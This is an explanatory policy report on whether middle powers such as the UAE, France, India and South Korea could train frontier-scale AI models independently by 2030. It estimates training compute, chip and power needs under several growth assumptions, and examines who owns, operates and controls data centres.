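# Which middle powers could train frontier-scale AI models independently by 2030

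## What independent training of a frontier model means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them. Governments elsewhere have announced very large data centres, and some say these sites will let their countries build leading models of their own, an ambition usually called "sovereign AI". Whether any of these countries could do so by 2030 depends a good deal on how strictly one defines "frontier" and "independent", since even the United States would fail the strictest definition of "independent".

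### Training, chips and units

A large language model is essentially a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training run is the computation that sets those numbers, and it has two main parts. In the first, pretraining, the model receives passages of text and, at each point, outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. Software compares that output with the word that actually follows and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct word more likely. The run repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word.

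Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and a program, another model or a person scores them. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The chips spend much of their time in this stage generating the attempts.

Both parts need AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by a research group that tracks AI's computing power, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the main examples, each costing tens of thousands of dollars. One chip is far from enough for a large model, so developers connect tens of thousands of them with very fast links so that the whole cluster can work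 on the same model. Ten thousand chips in one cluster are therefore more useful for training than the same number scattered over fifty sites.

Three units describe all this, and announcements tend to mix them up.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that they write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

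H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, measure the size of a stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains the conversion, which divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is crude because it covers only arithmetic speed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that newer chips can improve much more at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the model runs constantly.

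Data centres are usually measured in megawatts or gigawatts of electrical power, because builders have to secure power first and governments like to announce it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed somewhat more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that average, a one-gigawatt site would hold around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and more with newer chips, which do more work per watt.

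For example, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed (a share called utilisation), a single H100 would take about 8,000 years to complete 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 32,000 would take 90 days and, at the average above, draw a little over 20 megawatts. The 10^26 figure is illustrative, and a frontier model may need far more.

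### Which states count as middle powers

In this report, a middle power is a state with real economic and diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Some define middle powers by military and material strength, some by regional influence or behaviour in international bodies, and some by whether a state calls itself one.

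*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent attempt to apply the term "middle power" to AI. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage, through its market, regional influence or rules, over how companies deploy models built elsewhere. This definition has little to do with wealth. The twenty jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the European Union as a bloc.

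Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with 10^26 operations or more by 30 July 2026. They take this threshold from a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, and rely on outside estimates of how much computation each model took. None of the twenty jurisdictions meets the threshold. France and Canada come closest, since Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model carries "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and using that threshold instead could well change the result for France or Canada.

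The list works for comparing laws but is less useful for finding countries that might train a large model. It includes Kenya and Peru but not Saudi Arabia, which plans some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, lists sixteen countries plus the EU, including Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Vietnam but not Brazil or the African states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term "AI bridge powers" for mid-sized economies with substantial AI talent and resources, which it proposes combining.

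Nine states come up repeatedly in the debate over independent training: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, France, India, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. All nine are on the Chatham House list, and all but Saudi Arabia are on the list of twenty.

### Three readings of "frontier-scale by 2030"

A fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations works for a law, but it ages badly. Chips get faster and cheaper, so by 2030 a country might cross that line with a model that trails the leaders by years. Meanwhile algorithmic efficiency improves, which means that developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and a very good model might stay under the line. The goal has to refer to what the model can do, and to when. There are at least three versions of it:

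- Goal A: by 2030, reproduce the ability of the best models of late 2026.
- Goal B: stay about a year behind the leaders, so that the country's best model in 2030 is as good as the leaders' best of 2029.
- Goal C: match the leaders of 2030.

Goal A has a fairly definite target, which is for a country to have its own model score about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 2030. Epoch AI calculates the index by combining the results of many tests into a single score. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A country that met the goal would have a model as capable as the world's best from four years earlier. That would be very valuable to a government that fears losing access to foreign models, but less so to a company that has to compete with the leaders of 2030.

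That target is also fixed, and the cost of reaching it falls over time, whereas Goals B and C move as the leaders advance. A country that wants to remain a year behind needs a new training run every year or so, each at whatever scale the leaders have reached by then, and enough chips, staff and money to keep going.

Abecassis and colleagues find the same difference. They think that Europe and the other bridge powers, if they pooled their computing power, would probably have enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take significantly more investment. They are much more pessimistic about a mid-sized economy on its own, which they say faces barriers that are likely "insurmountable" because computing power, talent, data and ownership of models are all concentrated elsewhere. This argument is strong against goal C and fair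 against goal B, but much weaker against goal A, because a latecomer would benefit from four years of falling computing prices and from methods that others have published. They are also arguing for a joint project, and pessimism about going it alone helps their case.

Few governments seem to be aiming for goal C. In Chatham House's reading of national strategies, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while middle powers are more likely to focus on particular fields and prepare for the AI that others build. Companies can be, or at least sound, more ambitious than their governments. Mistral, for example, mocks the "religious" pursuit of human-level AI but still markets itself as a frontier company.

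### Degrees of independence

In the weakest form of independence, a national company trains a model on chips rented from a foreign firm. The company chooses the data and methods and keeps the finished parameters. Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on a few cloud companies for computing power, according to Epoch AI. But they rent mostly from firms under their own government, while an Indian or French developer renting from the same firms depends on the decisions of a government it has no say in.

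Training on nationally owned chips gives a country more independence than renting them from a foreign owner. Its own state bodies or companies own and operate the machines, so no foreign owner can end its access. The country still depends on the foreign manufacturer, and it is still subject to the export licence, usually American, under which it obtained the chips and to the conditions attached to that licence.

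A country can host chips without owning them. Much of what middle powers announce is hosted compute, meaning chips that are in the country but that foreign companies own, operate or have reserved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can reach many of these systems from anywhere through the cloud. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find the same split between ownership and location throughout the AI supply chain. Swiss companies are active at nine points in that chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. In Vietnam, activity takes place at four points, but Vietnamese companies are active at only one. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither a company's headquarters nor a factory's location is enough to show that a government has control.

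The hardest test of independence is whether a country could keep training a model after a foreign supplier cuts it off. Its government would need commandable compute, meaning chips it could keep on its own training run for months against the wishes of the foreign supplier or operator. A cut-off might stop deliveries of chips or spare parts, close cloud accounts, or block software updates. It can also block access to finished models, as the American cut-off of Anthropic's Claude models did in June 2026. National ownership helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that a government could keep training. A government could also try to seize rented chips on its territory, but it would then have to keep them running without the people who know how.

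No country makes everything it needs to train a frontier model, so requiring this would be useless as a test of independence. Some politicians do talk in these terms, and Chatham House quotes South Korea's lead AI strategist on "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design to data-centre capacity, and most countries are present in only a few. American companies design most of the leading chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes largely from South Korea, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from the Netherlands.

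China has tried hardest to do without foreign suppliers, but it still depends on them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Because both the United States and China would fail a test of complete self-sufficiency, such a test cannot distinguish between middle powers such as France and India.

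A middle power could not end its dependence on foreign chips by 2030. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes that chip production is now limiting the AI build-out, that new manufacturing capacity takes years to add, and that the shortage gives the United States more leverage over where chips go. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes the idea of "partial sovereignty", where a state controls some layers of its AI stack and knowingly depends on others for the rest. India, for example, builds its own language models and datasets on American chips and, for much of the work, American clouds. The useful question is which dependencies could stop a training run, and how fast. A country that cannot make chips can keep using the ones it has while they still work, as long as nobody else can switch them off.

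### Where the computing power is now

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have received roughly 18%. These are the newest figures by country, dated 27 October 2026, and are based on customs records and domestic production data.

Older figures are still widely cited. Abecassis and colleagues and CSET both give the United States 75% and China 15%, and Abecassis and colleagues also give the EU 5%. These estimates may not count the same things as newer ones, so the difference does not show that China's share has fallen.

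Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the middle powers' 18% would be about 3 million, nearly a hundred times the 32,000 in the worked example above. (The share and the total come from different datasets, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.) But those chips are spread over dozens of countries, and many belong to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the 72% above only by coincidence, since that figure measures where chips are rather than who owns them. When Microsoft fills a data centre in France, both France's share by location and Microsoft's share by ownership rise. The middle powers' nationally owned share must therefore be smaller than 18%, though nobody seems to have published a figure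 for it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the 71%, does not break ownership down by the country where the chips are.

The shares could shift by 2030, but probably not by much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach around 11% of the world total by then. It lists gigawatt-scale announcements in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil totaling almost 24 gigawatts, but acknowledges that projects of this size are more likely to fail there than in the United States or Europe. The total includes sites that foreign companies will own or use.

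## How much computing power a frontier model takes, now and in 2030

The size of a training run depends on how many chips work on it, how fast each chip is, what share of that speed the run achieves and how long it lasts. Multiplying these gives the total:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

At the 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the chips needed to finish it in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000, the earlier figure, and a run of 5×10^26 FLOP needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

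Utilisation stays far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and because some part of a cluster this size is usually broken. The 10^26 run would need 43,000 chips at 30% utilisation and 26,000 at 50%.

A developer with fewer chips can also train for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who started later with better ones would do more with the same money. A nine-month run needs a third as many chips as a 90-day run, which is about the largest reduction a developer can get by training for longer.

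Epoch AI understands that major labs now widely train in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed above, so a team that can train well in 8-bit might need only half as many chips. The estimates below use 16-bit, so they are somewhat high for the most skilled developers.

### What current runs use

Most leading developers keep the size of their training runs secret, so outsiders estimate it from available information on chips, training time and prices. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Many people assumed that the best models of 2026 took more computing power to train.

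In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that point the other way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less. According to a forum user, McCandlish clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

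One leading developer has been training some of the best models in runs that 32,000 H100s could finish in three months. That is a small cluster by 2026 standards. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, though, and these may well be the largest and most capable models. Anthropic's largest Claude models are Mythos and Fable. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times more, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter replying to backslashN, guesses, partly from prices and chip types, that Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take around 1.5×10^27. Nesov had also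 guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computation, but halved the figure after the announcement, which gives some idea of how far off such estimates can be.

A newcomer might also need more computation than Anthropic to get the same result. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A national lab without Anthropic's unpublished methods would presumably train less efficiently than those competitors, at least at first.

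All of this makes 5×10^26 FLOP a reasonable guess for a top training run at the end of 2026. That is more compute than most Claude models used, somewhat more than Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, and the same as Grok 4, which was almost eighteen months old by then. The guess could be too high or too low by a factor of about three.

### How large runs could be in 2030

The size of a top run in 2030 depends mostly on the growth rate one assumes, and there are two obvious candidates.

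A low growth rate would be 2.5× a year, which is how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew at the same rate, doubling every nine months. A high rate would be 5× a year, the top of the 4–5× trend that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for the largest training runs, though it warns that it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

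At the low rate, the compute used in a training run grows about 39-fold over the four years to the end of 2030, from 5×10^26 to about 2×10^28 FLOP, and a 90-day run would need about 6 million H100-equivalents. At the high rate, it grows 625-fold to about 3×10^29 FLOP, and a 90-day run would need about 100 million.

The average of 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in the previous section covers only the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* notes that servers and data centres add overheads. OpenAI's fleet is a better guide to total power because the company has disclosed the capacity of its data centres. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the low projection needs about 7 gigawatts and the high one about 110.

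But chips will do more work per watt by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, which implies that computing power per watt improves by about 1.4× a year. OpenAI's fleet gives a slightly lower rate of 1.3×, since its power tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled. At these rates, four more years would cut the power needed to between a quarter and a third of what it would otherwise be, or about 2 gigawatts for the low projection and about 30 for the high one.

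The high projection looks very hard to reach. A hundred million H100-equivalents is five times all the AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The largest site in Epoch AI's data through January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with plans for 3.7 million, so a run of this size would have to span dozens of such sites or wait for far bigger ones. Two of the things that have driven growth so far are also running out:

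- Longer runs. Training time has grown by about 1.4× a year and accounts for about a third of the growth in run size since 2018. Epoch AI expects it to hit the nine-month limit around 2027. Without it, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.
- A rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole, which they can do only until they use most of its output. After that, Epoch AI estimates, growth of 4× a year would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

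The low projection also assumes rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing by about 70% a year. If total AI investment grew at that pace from roughly $1 trillion in 2026, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, compared with world output of a little over $100 trillion today. The computing power used in a single run could still grow by 2.5× a year without all that investment, because a 5×10^26 run uses less than 1% of the world's AI chips for 90 days, and developers could devote a larger share to one run.

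Runs might also hardly grow. In an article described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan predicts that even a developer that put no limit on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, because recent gains in ability have come mostly from better algorithms. If this is right, a frontier run in 2030 could still fit on 32,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 35 megawatts today and perhaps 10 by then. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it to find better algorithms. A middle power might therefore have enough chips for the run but lack the algorithms to carry it out.

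### How better methods lower the bar

Researchers disagree about how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for goal A (matching the best models of late 2026). Over four years, even small differences between their estimated rates compound into very large differences in the computing power needed.

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress are close to 3× a year, meaning that each year a developer needs a third of the previous year's computation to reach the same ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, or 2.8× a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated around 3× from the falling prices of open models. Epoch AI gives a range of 2× to 6×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)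 puts the results of many tests on one scale to compare old and new models, and arrives at about 6×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16–60× a year, far above all of these. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It picked out the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computation so far and drew a line through them. The older figure of 3× comes from pretraining between 2012 and 2023, whereas MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pretraining. MIRI's figure is also closer to a middle power's situation, because a latecomer can use published methods, already knows that the result is possible, and can train on text written by stronger models.

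Starting from 5×10^26 FLOP, four years of progress at these rates would have the following effect on the cost of goal A:

| Improvement a year | Size of run in late 2030 (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3×10^25 | 10,000 |
| 3× | 6×10^24 | 2,000 |
| 6× | 4×10^23 | 120 |
| 16× | 8×10^21 | 3 |

The last row is hard to believe, since it implies that three chips could train one of the best models of 2026. The rate behind it was measured over two years of fast catching up and probably won't hold for another four. A government would do better to plan with 2× or 3×, particularly since the leaders don't publish all their methods. Even at 2×, the final run would need 10,000 H100-equivalents and about 11 megawatts at today's efficiency. Hardware is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.35× a year, which more than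 triples it over four years.

Goal B falls in between, because a country that stays a year behind the leaders benefits from only one year of better methods. At the low growth rate, the leaders' training run of late 2029 would take about 8×10^27 FLOP, and a follower using methods 3× more efficient would need a third of that.

The next table compares the goals, assuming algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The last column accounts for better chips.

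| Goal | Growth of the leaders' runs | Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power at today's efficiency | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: match late 2026 | makes no difference | 6×10^24 | 2,000 | 2 MW | under 1 MW |
| B: a year behind | 2.5× a year | 3×10^27 | 840,000 | 0.9 GW | 0.3 GW |
| B: a year behind | 5× a year | 2×10^28 | 6.7 million | 7 GW | 2 GW |
| C: match 2030 | none, runs stay at 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 35 MW | 10 MW |
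| C: match 2030 | 2.5× a year | 2×10^28 | 6.3 million | 7 GW | 2 GW |
| C: match 2030 | 5× a year | 3×10^29 | 100 million | 110 GW | 30 GW |

Goal A needs so little computing power that a shortage of chips alone would hardly stop any of the nine candidate countries. The computing power needed for Goal C varies by a factor of 3,000 between its lowest and highest rows, so any confident figure for how many gigawatts a country needs "for frontier AI" in 2030 depends on a strong, usually unstated assumption about growth.

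### Why one run is not enough

These figures cover only the final training run, but every developer needs computing power for other work too. Before that run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which data, model designs and training methods work. Some runs fail or produce a model that isn't worth releasing. Once the model is finished, the developer needs chips to run it for users.

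Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why researchers can't simply think harder. They come up with ideas and write the code, but only an experiment shows which ideas are any good, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Under this formula, a national lab with as much research labour as a leading developer but a tenth of its research chips would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. To match the leader, it would need between six and seven times as much labour, human or AI. The exponents are one modeller's choice, and Tadepalli's main argument doesn't depend on them, but they illustrate why a lab with few chips would struggle with goals B and C even if each final run were small.

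Leading developers use most of their research computing power for work other than final training runs. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of its accounts, as summarised by Longterm Wiki. Of this, $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion probably went to experiments and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and that other labs spend more on experiments than on final runs.

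The same work estimates how much computing power the five best-equipped developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 600,000. These estimates are very uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for other things. Still, Anthropic's total is 37 times what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs over 90 days. The half of OpenAI's computing power used for research, around 870,000 H100-equivalents, could have carried out five runs of 5×10^26 FLOP at once.

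Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of this computing power. Kaplan compares models using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, meaning they were about equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Nearly all of that gain came from later training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with identical pretraining loss and scores rising from 130 to 140.5. Developers also have to build and test the tasks that the model practises on during reinforcement learning, so experiments continue after pretraining.

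The final training run has become a small part of what frontier developers spend on computing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at 3× a year, but from a higher base. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

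OpenAI's bill for 2025 also gives a rough estimate of the cost of one training run. The company had about a million H100-equivalents on average over the year, so it paid around $15,000 for each for the year. At that price, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $120 million and one of 5×10^26 FLOP about $600 million. Many governments could afford either, but the smaller run costs just over 1% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter. A company's total spending on training is also much higher than the cost of a final run. Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion.

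A middle power wouldn't have to copy all of this. For goal A, it could skip many experiments, since much of what the leaders learned in 2026 will be public by 2030, and it could limit the model to ministries, universities and a few companies instead of serving a billion people. Five times the computing power of the final run seems a fair allowance, which is roughly the ratio of OpenAI's research chips to a 5×10^26 run. That is 10,000 H100-equivalents at the 3× rate of algorithmic progress, or 50,000 at the more cautious 2×. For goals B and C, the leaders' whole fleets are a better comparison, because a country has to keep finding improvements as fast, or nearly as fast, as they do. OpenAI internally expects its data centres to reach at least about ten gigawatts in 2027.

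### Which announcements to count

How much of an announced data centre will be available for training by 2030 depends on how far the project has got.

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI (2025) had already found that this was possible even at gigawatt scale. Colossus 2, for example, had no working chips in February 2025, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that October and 560,000 by April 2026.

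Other projects are moving more slowly, or in smaller steps than their announced size suggests. Meta's Hyperion has been in Epoch AI's data since December 2024, but its first chips weren't due until after December 2026. Five of OpenAI's American "Stargate" sites, in Michigan, New Mexico, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, had no working chips when Epoch AI last recorded them in February or March 2026. In Portugal, the British company Nscale is equipping a campus at Sines for Microsoft. The campus grew from nothing in October 2024 to 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, which is 7% of the 470,000 planned by September 2027.

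It helps to sort announcements into four stages:

- Pledged: a government or company has named a figure, but nobody has to pay it. This is evidence of intention and counts for nothing in an estimate of computing power.
- Financed: investors or lenders have committed money to a specific phase. Only that phase counts, and only as a possibility. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the cost of the largest build-outs at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond the developers' current profits. It concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic, but few national developers have customers on anything like that scale.
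- Under construction: outsiders can see the buildings and power equipment going up. The phase probably counts by 2030, if the owner has also secured the chips and the electricity.
- Running: the chips are installed and working. These count in full.

A data centre's power in gigawatts is only a rough guide to its computing power. Epoch AI notes that a site's total power is higher than the power available to its computing equipment, because cooling and other systems take a share, and that it is often unclear which figure an announcement gives. At OpenAI's average, one gigawatt of data-centre capacity holds about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and a one-gigawatt site that opens in 2030 might hold three or four times as many.

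A 90-day training run that finishes by the end of 2030 has to start by early October of that year. If construction takes two years, builders would have to break ground by October 2028, or earlier if researchers are to run their experiments on the same chips first. A campus that is still only pledged in October 2028 would have to be built faster than most of the largest American sites have been.

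## Who decides what a data centre is used for

A data centre that opens on time helps a national training run only if the team training the model can use its chips. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may run the cluster, and a fourth may have reserved all of its capacity for five years. Announcements usually give a site's location and size, which reveal little about these arrangements.

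### Five questions to ask of a site

Five questions help to separate a data centre that a government could direct from one that merely stands on its soil.

1. **Who owns the land and the power supply?** The owner can evict a tenant or cut off the electricity. The host government can often do the same by law, even where a private company owns both. This is enough to stop a training run but not to start one.
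2. **Who owns the chips?** The owner can lease them to someone else when a contract ends, or sell them.
3. **Who operates the cluster and holds the administrator credentials?** Administrators create accounts, assign chips to jobs and install updates. An owner without the credentials has to ask the operator to do these things.
4. **Who has contracted for its use?** A customer may have reserved the chips for years, in which case even a site that a country owns outright could have no room for a national run.
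5. **Whose law binds the owner and the chip supplier?** A company has to obey its home government as well as its host. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* gives two examples. The American CLOUD Act compels American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to help state intelligence, including abroad.

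Governments have worried for years about who controls data centres, mostly because of the data they hold. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) describes how Canada distinguishes where data is stored from who controls it, and how France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies cloud services partly for their protection against foreign laws. Training adds another concern, because a lab needs to use the machines for months at a time. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) is more relevant to this concern because it covers who can "administer, access, approve".

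Cloud companies have responded to the demand with products they call "sovereign". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys those sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It finds that they can give a country more control over its computing and data, but often change the form of its dependence on the seller without ending it. A country therefore can't answer any of the five questions from the word "sovereign" in a product's name.

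### An invented 100-megawatt site

Suppose the national electricity company of a middle power builds a 100-megawatt data centre. With as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet, it would hold about 90,000 and could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days. It would also be more than enough for goal A, including experiments, even under the cautious assumption about algorithmic progress.

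In the starting case, a national company owns the chips, its own engineers operate the cluster, and a national lab has reserved all of its capacity. Only the chip supplier, an American company, is foreign. The site counts as nationally owned compute, and the lab could start a training run immediately. The table shows what happens when one of these facts changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Who decides what runs | What the government can do about it |
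|---|---|---|
| A foreign property company buys the land and power equipment | The national lab, as before | Almost everything it could before, since its law still covers the site |
| An American cloud company owns the chips and leases them out | The national lab, until the lease ends | Secure a long lease, or buy the chips |
| An American company operates the cluster | The national lab, as long as the operator carries out its requests | Demand a set of credentials and train its own administrators |
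| A foreign AI developer reserves 80% of the chips | The developer for most of the site | Use the remaining 18,000 H100-equivalents, on which the same run takes about 160 days |
| An American investor buys the company that owns the chips | The national lab, unless American law forbids it | Block the sale, if it acts in time |

A change of landlord matters least, although host countries usually contribute the land and power. A change of operator matters a lot but is easy to miss, because a national company still owns the chips and they haven't moved.

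In practice, the ownership, operation and use of the chips change together. A country could announce a 100-megawatt AI data centre where an American company owns the chips, operates them and rents them to an American AI developer. The national lab would then have no chips there to train on.

Even the first version of the site may not be commandable compute, since the chip supplier is still American.

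### Levels of compute sovereignty

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu tried to measure control across many countries at once, using fewer questions. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") divides control into three levels: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The researchers took a census of nine public cloud providers that make up about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

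ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were spread across 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the EU 27. On the second level, which requires domestic companies to operate the data centres, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified as sovereign.

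However, the census counts regions without measuring their size. China's 22 is close to America's 26, but the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China. The census also leaves out private clusters and small local clouds, though Hawkins and colleagues accept that the local clouds may matter in their home markets. Including both could change the result for a country such as India or South Korea. The three levels also don't account for the customer, so a site that a national company owns but a foreign developer has fully booked would pass the second level.

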